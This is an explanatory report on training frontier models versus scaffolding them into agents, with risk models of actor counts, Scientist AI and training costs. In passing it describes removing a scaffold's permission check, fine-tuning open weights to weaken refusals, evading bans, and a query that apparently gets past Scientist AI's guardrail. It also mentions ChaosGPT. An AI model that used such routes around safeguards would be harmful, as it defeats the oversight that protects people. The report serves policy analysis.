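# Training a Frontier Model versus Scaffolding an Existing Model into an Autonomous Agent

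## How a model is trained and how an agent is built around it

An AI agent is a language model joined to an ordinary computer program, called a scaffold (or, by many engineers, a "harness"), that lets it act. The model produces text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or searching the web, then returns the results to the model. They can repeat this for many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

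Only a few organisations can train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. A competent programmer can write a scaffold, and a less skilled person can download one. Whether training or scaffolding limits the number of people who could build a dangerous agent, such as one that breaks into computer networks, depends a good deal on how much of an agent's skill comes from the model and how much from the program around it. That division has shifted since 2023.

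### Training the model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights typically start random, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum

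L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t. If the network gave the true next token a probability near 1, that token adds almost nothing to the sum; if it gave a probability near 0, the token adds a lot. Nobody has to label anything, because the text contains its own answers. Whatever helps to predict text (grammar, facts, programming languages, the way a proof usually runs) tends to end up in the weights.

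In Understanding AI's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of thinking*, Lambert, who works on post-training, describes raw pretrained models as mostly autocomplete. Such a model may respond to a question with four more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. However, developers now mix some question-and-answer material into pretraining too.

Post-training is the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable product. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples, including examples of tool requests if it will be used as an agent. The online primer *Agentic RL* describes this as imitation. The model learns what a tool request looks like, what it usually contains and roughly when people make one, but it gets no reward for a request that worked. The primer still puts imitation first, because a model that starts experimenting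 without it mostly produces invalid requests.

Imitation runs out fairly soon. A survey by Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Pipelines*, gives the reason: complete step-by-step records of long tasks cost too much for people to write, and records that a model generates can be no better than that model. Reinforcement learning gets round the shortage by scoring outcomes. The developer puts the model in an environment, say a code repository with a failing test, lets it try, and rewards it if the test passes. In the survey's notation the developer is looking for the weights

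θ* = arg max_θ E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ

where τ is a whole attempt from first step to final answer, π_θ is the model's current tendency to produce one output or another, and R(τ) is the reward.

One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries the repair eight times and two attempts pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the algorithm uses these differences to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, so it doesn't need a demonstration of how to fix the bug.

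Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this kind of training, with automatically checkable rewards, the major new stage of 2025, and says models learn from it to break problems into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison 2025). The method also spread beyond the closed laboratories. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model and released the weights. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* credits that paper with showing that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning-like behaviour.

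Post-training cannot replace pretraining, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds now and then. In the example above, if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the rewards provide no signal for the update. Sang and colleagues make the general point that a network with random weights would explore worthless actions, while a pretrained one starts from plausible ones. But a developer can obtain a model that someone else pretrained and post-train it further, for much less than the model cost to make.

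### The loop that makes an agent

Even a fully trained model only outputs text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a command or check whether its code works (Sukhareva, 2026, *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*). The scaffold supplies these abilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes it as a layer between the model and the world that converts incoming information into a form the model can take, then finds and executes the commands in the model's output.

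```
text = instructions + list_of_tools + goal
for step in 1 .. max_steps:
    output = model(text)
    text = text + output
    if output has no tool request:
        return output                  # finished
    if allowed(output.request):
        result = run(output.request)
    else: result = "not permitted"
    text = text + result
```

The model runs in the third line, and everything else is conventional programming. The loop stops when it reaches the step limit or when the model produces a message with no tool request.

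Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI, an agent that works on software from a terminal window, handles a small task. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a project. The model's first input contains general instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note about which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model outputs a request to run a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command and appends the file's contents to the input.

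On the second pass the model receives all of the earlier text plus the README. Bolin skips this pass, but something like it has to happen: the model outputs a request to write the diagram into the file, the scaffold makes the change, and a confirmation goes onto the end of the text. On the third pass there is no tool request, only a message that the diagram is in place, and the loop ends. (The user then objects that the diagram lacks a bike shed. The loop starts again, with the whole conversation as its opening text.)

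The weights stay the same throughout, so only the text carries information from one pass to the next. The text grows with each pass, and the scaffold resends all of it every time. If each pass adds k tokens, then n passes send k·n(n+1)/2 tokens in total. A hundred passes of 1,000 tokens each produce a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but the scaffold sends about five million in total. Bolin acknowledges that this growth is quadratic. With caching, the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged beginning of the text, so the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation.

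### Planning, memory and sub-agents

A bare loop is enough for the README task, but on a job of two hundred steps it starts to fail in fairly predictable ways. Builders have added a part to address each type of failure.

One way an agent fails is by finishing one subtask and dropping the others. Early remedies worked through the prompt. Some asked the model to reason before answering, and a method named ReAct had it alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. Codex CLI includes a tool that only updates a written task plan. Each update repeats the remaining steps at the end of the text the model reads, where they can shape its next output.

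Memory is the harder problem. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could use it all up. Codex CLI therefore replaces the history with a shorter version when the text passes a set length. Users originally had to trigger this by hand, but it now happens automatically. Shortening can lose important details, so scaffolds may also let the model write notes to a file, or store old text in a database and search it for passages relevant to the current step. Notes in a file also remain available after the session ends.

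An agent can use sub-agents to keep its context uncluttered. Suppose it must find one setting somewhere in fifty files. If it reads them all itself, their contents stay in its context for the rest of the job. Instead, it can delegate the search to a sub-agent, which is another run of the same loop with a fresh context and a narrow goal, and get back only the sub-agent's final message. Several sub-agents can run at once. But the main agent has only their reports to go on, so it can't easily tell when one is wrong.

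Sukhareva lists two more jobs for the scaffold. It keeps long tasks going by saving progress, retrying failed operations and resuming after interruptions, and it applies policy, which is the `allowed` test in the loop above. That test protects ordinary users from an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't restrain someone who builds an agent to do harm, because that person controls the program and can delete the line. The remaining restraints are outside the scaffold, in the model's trained refusals and in whatever the company that runs the model can see and block.

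### Two thresholds and two routes to a model

In the rest of this report, the training threshold means the money, chips, data and skill needed to train a frontier model. The scaffolding threshold means the skill, money and model access needed to turn an existing model into a working agent.

That definition includes model access because a scaffold cannot work without a model. There are two ways to get one. The first is to use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once a copy is on someone else's machine, the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back, and the new owner can train it further to weaken its refusals. The owner needs hardware to run it, but small models don't need much. In August 2025, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b ran on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre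 chip, and its smaller version ran on a consumer graphics card. In August 2026, Sukhareva described a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as able to run on Mac Minis.

The biggest open-weight models need much more than that, and many users rent them from hosting companies. One host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*. A hosting company could refuse or ban a renter, but a renter using a popular open-weight model can switch to another host or, as a last resort, download the model.

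With API access, the model stays on its provider's servers, and the scaffold sends text over the internet and gets text back. The user needs no special hardware and can use closed models that nobody can download. But the provider can monitor the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. Bolin mentions that OpenAI does not keep the data of customers with a "zero data retention" arrangement, which presumably leaves less to examine if something looks wrong a month later.

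The two routes are nearly interchangeable from the scaffold's side. Users can set the address to which Codex CLI sends its text, and it accepts any server that follows the same protocol. The safety benchmark *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran three closed models and two open-weight ones in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, and changed only the model's address. A banned user therefore loses one model but keeps the scaffold, and how much the ban hurts depends on how good the next available model is.

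A group that post-trains an open-weight model for agent work falls between the two thresholds, because this takes more than scaffolding skill but far less than training a frontier model. The threshold for building a "working" agent also depends on the task. An agent that edits a README requires almost nothing of its builder. An agent for a week-long intrusion into a defended network might use almost the same loop, but its builder would have to supply suitable tools, test the agent and recognise when it was failing.

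### From Auto-GPT to trained agents

On March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that ran GPT-4 through the API. The user typed in a name, a role and a handful of goals, and the program then repeated a cycle that Grootendorst describes in *Decoding Auto-GPT*: fill the prompt with summarised history, have GPT-4 propose an action, execute the action, convert both input and output into a searchable numerical form, and save that to a database. Auto-GPT had crude versions of the loop, the planning and the memory, and anyone with a paid OpenAI account could run it.

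AutoGPT became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it mostly didn't work. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried it that April along with a similar program, BabyAGI, and found no practical use that either handled well. The forum post *On AutoGPT* noted that few people were showing off results, but predicted that later versions would have better memory and focus. According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the agent typically failed by repeating the same task in a loop, or by inventing a step and getting stuck, with little outside feedback to correct it.

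Several causes overlapped, and no evidence from 2023 cleanly separates them. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 to carry long tasks through. The context window was small, so the record of a completed subtask could drop out of the text, and the model would then propose the subtask again. The scaffold was only a few weeks old. In one episode, somebody gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted some rude tweets about people. Despite its goal and the free scaffold, the agent was harmless because the model of the day could not accomplish much over many steps.

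Developers have since addressed that weakness by training agentic skill into the model. Sang and colleagues write the older design as a = f_pipeline(π_θ), where a hand-built program f turns the model's output into the agent's action a. They think such designs are brittle because prompting only makes a pattern of steps look plausible in context, and the pattern breaks down when the task moves away from the examples. In the newer design, written π_agent ≡ π_θ, the agent's behaviour is the model's behaviour. Their survey traces the change through OpenAI's o1, which learned to plan through reinforcement learning, and o3, which learned when to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. In MemAct, a research system, the model also learns to trim its own history by calling a tool.

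Two research assistants, both called Deep Research, illustrate the difference. Google's early version used an engineered sequence to search repeatedly and then write a report. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of o3 for its product, so the model chooses the next search.

Taken literally, the identity π_agent ≡ π_θ is too strong. Some program still has to run the commands, store the files and enforce the permissions, and swapping one scaffold for another still changes test scores. The judgement about what to do next, which Auto-GPT's prompts failed to supply, has moved into the weights, and this shift is still under way. Sang and colleagues expect collaboration between several agents to follow, and *MLExpert* (2026) cites a model, Ornith-1.5, whose reinforcement learning covers building scaffolds as well as solving tasks. Users of such a model get part of the scaffold-building with the weights.

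This moves the two thresholds in different directions. A builder in 2026 needs less ingenuity than Richards did, because much of the skill is already in the model and available to everyone who has access to it. For the same reason, the builder depends more on whoever trained the model. Clever prompting is a poor substitute for that training, as Auto-GPT's users found.

Most builders no longer have to write the scaffold either. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, Alibaba's Qwen team offers Qwen Code CLI, and the Chinese company Moonshot has published its own scaffold, Kimi Code. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, spread fastest. Wei and colleagues report that it went viral in late January 2026 and drew millions of users within weeks. It runs on the user's own machine with a model the user chooses, and users can give it access to their files, email accounts and cryptocurrency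 wallets. Millions of people have therefore already used a scaffold to run an agent for everyday tasks, many of them without writing any code.

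## How the number of capable actors affects the risk

Nearly everyone who runs an agent like OpenClaw just wants help with everyday tasks. But a tiny chance per person can become a large chance overall if there are enough people. Suppose n actors could each build a dangerous agent, and each has the same probability p of doing so in a given year, whatever the others do. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one does is

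P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, an illustrative value rather than an estimate, P is about 9.6% with ten actors, passes 50% at 69, and exceeds 99.9% with a thousand. Adding years has the same effect as adding actors, so P is 63% for both ten actors over ten years and a hundred actors in one year.

For small p, the risk depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of dangerous agents per year. If the number of actors rises from ten to a thousand, p has to fall about a hundredfold, for example from 1% to 0.01% per year, to keep the risk the same. A government can inspect ten companies, but it would probably find it much harder to make a thousand actors, most of whom it couldn't name, a hundred times more careful.

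### Unequal and linked actors

The formula gives every actor the same p. If the probabilities differ, (1 − p)^n becomes the product (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Spreading the same average unevenly makes little difference: ten actors at 1% give 9.6%, while one actor at 10% and nine at zero give 10%. It matters more whether newcomers resemble the existing actors. If 990 hobbyists at 0.001% each join ten actors at 1%, P rises only to about 10.5%, although n has grown a hundredfold. Newcomers could also have a higher p than the existing actors. An extortion gang, for example, has less to lose than a company that trains frontier models and has investors, lawyers and a reputation to protect.

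The assumption that actors succeed independently is the shakier one. Agent builders draw on the same handful of models and scaffolds, so their chances rise and fall together. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody publishes a model good enough for some attack. If that happens, each actor has a 10% chance of building the agent, and otherwise nobody can. Each actor's overall probability is still 1%, but with a thousand actors, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 10%, instead of over 99.9% under independence. The long-run average is ten dangerous agents a year in both cases, but when actors depend on the same model, about a hundred appear in one year out of ten and none in the others.

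A successful attack can also change the risk from other actors, either by teaching imitators or by alerting defenders, who then close the gap. The formula includes neither effect, so it is best read as a warning that small probabilities add up in large groups, not as a forecast.

### The unilateralist's curse

Both malice and honest misjudgement can contribute to p, and *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that misjudgement is enough by itself. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859, reportedly expecting little harm and some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

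In their model, each of n agents wants to go ahead with an initiative only if its true value V* is positive. The agents can't observe V*, so each relies on an estimate V* + d, where d is a random error with cumulative distribution F, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly goes ahead is p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one does is 1 − F(−V*)^n, which is the same as the earlier formula. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and V* is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

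Nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody leans towards optimism, since the errors are symmetric. The group still acts too often because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to settle near the truth while its highest estimate climbs further above it. (Auction theorists call the commercial version the winner's curse: the bidder who most overrates the goods gets them, and overpays.)

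AI developers are in the same situation. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights and a researcher who removes the refusals from a copy to help security testers may both sincerely expect to do good. If fifty others considered the same step and declined, their restraint has no effect once the fifty-first goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though that takes time, they may not be able to find one another, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step. An agent can also correct its estimate alone by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it worse. In one example, where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. Agents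 can also keep their own opinions but act according to a law, a majority vote or a guess at how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they halted recombinant DNA research until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 could agree on guidelines.

Agents who correct for the unilateralist's curse escape much of it, and the forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticizes people for treating it as a flaw that affects all agents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the idea by pointing to the original paper's admission that it is not at all clear that deferring to the group would have helped historically. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the American war in Vietnam, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people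 may just remember the mavericks who turned out to be right, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse did them good.

That dispute is hard to settle from anecdotes. For agent builders, whether anyone can undo a mistake probably matters more, because the curse is worse when nobody can, and nobody can recall published weights. The remedies also depend on people who want the common good and realise what situation they are in. Holding a vote is feasible for a dozen companies but not for thousands of anonymous downloaders, and the ones who meant harm would ignore the result. National law helps within a country, but the outcome then depends on the most permissive government instead of the most optimistic individual.

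### Who counts towards n

To build an agent that can do a particular kind of harm, an actor needs a model capable enough for that harm, usable access to it, a working scaffold, computing power to run it, and intent. Access is usable if refusals, monitoring and bans do not stop the work. Because n counts only the actors who meet all five conditions, it cannot exceed the number who meet the condition that the fewest actors meet.

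Suppose, for illustration, that a million people can operate a suitable scaffold, 100,000 have the computing power, 20,000 have usable access to a good enough model, and 500 want to do the harm. Then n is at most 500, and another million scaffold users who don't want to do harm would not raise that limit. But if only 50 of those 500 people can operate the scaffold, n is at most 50, and an easier scaffold could raise it towards 500. So a condition can limit n even when it isn't the one the fewest people meet, if many of the people who want to do harm don't meet it.

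Intent here means willingness to run such an agent, whatever the motive, so n includes someone who releases an agent believing it is harmless. Since n includes only willing actors, p must be the chance that a willing and equipped actor succeeds. Otherwise, the same reluctance would lower the total twice.

### Four cases by the capability a harm requires

Depending on the harm, those able to build a dangerous agent may range from only a few companies to anyone. The table sorts harms by the most widely available kind of model that can cause them. This classification is the report's own.

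| Model that suffices for the harm | Actors who remain | What mainly caps n |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Individuals, criminal groups, companies and states with a scaffold, computing power and intent | Skill and intent |
| Only a model behind an API | Customers who get the work past the provider's safeguards; users of stolen accounts; the provider's own staff | The safeguards |
| Only a restricted model, open to approved customers | Those customers and their staff; intruders who take over their access; the developer's staff | The approval list and the security around it |
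| Only an unreleased model | The developer's staff; anyone able to steal the weights and run them; other organisations that can train an equal | Security and the training threshold |

The scaffolding threshold matters most for harms that an open-weight model is capable enough to cause. People who intend such harms need only skill and hardware, and free scaffolds remove part of the need for skill. The training threshold stopped limiting the number of capable actors for these harms once the developer published the weights. Other harms require a restricted or unreleased model. Almost everyone who could obtain one either works for an organisation with plenty of engineers or is skilled enough to break into one, so easier scaffolding would add hardly any capable actors. The training threshold still limits their number, because training an equally capable model is one of the few other ways to get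 one.

If a harm requires a model available only through an API, the number of capable actors depends on how well one or a few companies can detect misuse, and that can change within weeks. Banning a user has a real effect in this case because the user has no open-weight model to fall back on.

Harms can move between categories. A harm that open-weight models can't yet enable could become possible through a scaffold that gets more out of a weaker model, or through further training of an open-weight model. The cost of training a model to any given level of capability also keeps falling.

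### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model that fall in cost. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computing power for training, f_h gives the number of operations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Both functions improve over time, as chips get cheaper for the same work and algorithms need less work for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The trends they cite roughly account for this. If chips double in value for money every two years and algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, the cost falls about 160-fold in four years.

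Each improvement in efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and raises the performance a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders also move ahead (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a capability X and three actors: a large investor in computing power, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with X. The large investor can after one round of improvement, the company after a second, and the individual after a third, by which time the large investor's models are far beyond X. So a dangerous capability tends to start in the unreleased category and become more widely available, while the leading developers keep adding new ones to that category.

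That example assumes that actors use only models they have trained themselves. When Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption, capabilities can spread much faster. Small actors can use a leading model through an API or download published weights, and competitors, states or major terrorist groups might steal one. The user then pays only to run the model, because someone else paid to train it. The access effect may take years to bring a capability within an individual's budget, but a single release can do so in a day. The open-weight lag is therefore likely to be a better guide to the number of dangerous builders than the price of a training run.

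A leading developer that shelves a model it finds uncontrollable gains time, but the ability to build such a model continues to spread. In the opening example, P falls only from 9.6% to 8.6% when one of ten actors drops out. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause would probably work only while few actors have the capability, and that a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power. A developer has much more influence over n when it decides whether to release weights, because that decision can determine whether thousands of other people gain the capability.

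A company with the best model can also use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker models find them, which lowers p for everyone using those weaker models. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein predictor may still not find a cure for a toxic agent someone developed with a weaker one. It also works less well near a performance ceiling, where extra capability stops helping and followers catch up, although the leaders could still run many more copies.

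### Scientist AI and its conversion into an agent

A different approach is to change the model itself so that the most capable systems are not agents. Its best-known advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data and weighs them by probability. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, keeping no memory between questions.

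The Scientist AI proposal breaks agency into three components. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others, and intelligence is its knowledge and its ability to reason with that knowledge. According to the proposal, an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways it describes, so removing one would remove most of that danger. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but have no goals and be able to do nothing except report probabilities.

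Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could put the missing components back. The user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has a scaffold carry out the answer, and includes the new observations in the next question. This is the ordinary agent loop with a predictor in place of the usual model. In a spring 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a version that asks for the probability that a given action will achieve the goal. In symbols, the scaffold picks

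a_t = arg max_a Q(goal | a, h_t)

where Q is the predictor's probability, a is a candidate action and h_t is the record of everything so far. The predictor has no preference at any point. The goal is in the question, the affordances are in the tools, and the record serves as memory.

A scaffold can therefore supply two of the three components. LawZero's non-technical overview makes the same point about today's systems. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) says that a language model trained only to predict text has no goals as a predictor, but that a scaffold can easily give it some. The builder has to get the third component, intelligence, from whoever trained the model. If the weights of a highly capable predictor became public, n might end up close to its value for an equally capable agentic model.

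The risk might be somewhat lower at first, because a pure predictor could make a clumsy agent. Auto-GPT showed how badly a model with little training for long tasks can perform when it is run in a loop. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, raised this worry, and Bengio replied that developers could train the predictor on records of what agents did and what followed. That would probably make the predictor more useful, and also easier to convert into an agent.

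Bengio's group proposes several safeguards against conversion. A second copy of Scientist AI can act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an answer or action will cause harm and blocking it if that probability is above a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. Fornasiere and colleagues want access to be restricted and regulated, but think a public version could be safe if users may ask only about facts and may not ask how agents would behave. The question in the formula above seems to get around both rules, since it asks for the probability of an event given an action and needn't mention an agent, so the guardrail would have to catch it.

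All these measures require the developer to keep control of the model. Bengio said in the interview that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. The mathematical results do not cover that person either. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a bound on the chance that training produces a predictor that is itself dangerous:

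probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can increase that share. The paper argues that both are small if training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. But it does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

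The remaining objection is that other people will build dangerous agents anyway. Bengio's main answer is to compete with them. LawZero plans an agentic version of Scientist AI, with one network trained both to choose actions and to judge their harm, so that the part choosing actions doesn't learn to exploit gaps in the part judging them. If it were as capable as ordinary agents at a similar cost, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it, and governments could more easily demand proof of safety. LawZero has not yet shown this at scale. Bengio said it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and would begin with small models and with fine-tuning existing ones, which loses the mathematical guarantee.

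Bengio and colleagues also propose a political answer, global coordination, which they call the only solution to the race between companies and between countries. They say that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse. In the interview, Bengio proposed a coalition of countries that would develop AI safely, promise not to use it to dominate others, share the benefits and verify one another's compliance.

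Both answers are aimed at organisations that train frontier models. These are few, so persuading or binding even some of them could noticeably reduce the risk from restricted and unreleased models. Neither answer applies to someone who already has an open-weight model and a scaffold. The objection still holds for harms that such a model can cause, and Bengio and colleagues partly concede it in their 2025 paper. They write that regulations and treaties cannot remove the risk entirely, so humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. They leave open whether anyone can build such a defender safely, but hope Scientist AI will help to answer that.

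## Counts and costs of training, copying and running a frontier model

Frontier developers can reach an agreement more easily while there are few of them. The cost of training does much to keep their number small, and anyone can estimate that cost roughly from the number of arithmetic operations a training run needs.

### What a training run costs

Suppose a run needs C operations, each chip performs s useful operations per second, and an hour on one chip costs r dollars. Then

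cost = r × C / (3,600 × s)

Developers first reached C = 10^26 around the start of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at best, but chips spend part of any run waiting for data or for one another, so 4 × 10^14 is a fair value for s. A run of this size needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 100 days takes roughly 29,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

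The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $700 million on the same assumptions. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the number of operations their training uses) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have grown a little more slowly because chips keep getting cheaper for the same work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of national AI capability, cites growth of 3.5 times a year in the hardware and energy cost of the final training run. On that trend, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

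The result depends heavily on the assumed chip speed and price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate costs for two Chinese developers by assuming that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. With those ranges, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $120 million to $560 million. Rental prices also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

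Renting also assumes that somebody has built the cluster. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why OpenAI trained GPT-5 in 2025 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Training models to reason was also a cheaper way to improve them. By December 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At the speed assumed above, a 100-day run of 10^27 operations would occupy only about a sixth of them.

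### Spending before the final run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Much of this work reduces the risk of a failed final run. A developer that trains a model with a flawed recipe on 29,000 chips for 100 days may lose most of the $140 million it spent, so it tests the recipe at smaller scales first.

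Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Each total covers about a year.

At OpenAI's ratio, a developer whose final run costs $140 million would spend nearly $1.5 billion on research compute in total. A follower might avoid much of that spending by reading the leaders' papers, studying how their models behave or training on their outputs, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. If following saves a lot of experimentation, final runs should take a larger share of a follower's budget. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle it. The absolute sums may be more informative. At these ratios, Z.ai spent about $27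 million on a year of final runs, and MiniMax spent about $32 million.

### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected ten notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. "Notable" covers models that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important.

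Epoch first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money invested in the biggest cluster by the computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then measures how far other models have fallen below the largest run since 2010, and adjusts this distribution for the number of models it expects near the top. It projects how many notable models will appear each year, draws that many at random from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

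The central scenario extends past trends. The compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and the number of notable models rises 18% a year, which gives 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The total falls to 61 if investment levels off at $30 billion for the biggest cluster and only one or two developers keep up, and rises to 528 in an investment boom with many competitors.

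Most of the 235 models above the fixed threshold in 2030 would be far behind the frontier, because at 4.6-fold annual growth the largest run that year would be about 2,000 times the size of 2025's. The central scenario has only 11 models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and some of those would come from the same developer. The count of 235 still matters for harms that need only the ability of a 2025 frontier model, since many organisations could train such a model by 2030.

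The public record is too incomplete to check the projection. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025. It places only two above 10^26, Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 also exceeds 10^26, which makes three. The true number is almost certainly higher now, but leading developers rarely disclose training compute. When they don't, Epoch often estimates it from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the lower threshold of 10^25, which European law uses, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

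Epoch's projection also leaves out post-trained variants. It counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the model R1 is built on, as one model because R1 did not need a new pretraining run. This is sensible for measuring the training threshold, but it omits every group that improves someone else's model.

### Who trains and who publishes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, in H100 equivalents, five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

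| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch believes these five had more computing power than any other AI developer, though it says it knows the American industry best. The five have kept buying more computing power. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

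Even so, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The 29,000 chips in the cost example would be about 0.2% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation. Many cloud companies and governments could find that many, but far fewer also have the researchers, the data and a reason to spend perhaps ten times the cost of the final run on experiments.

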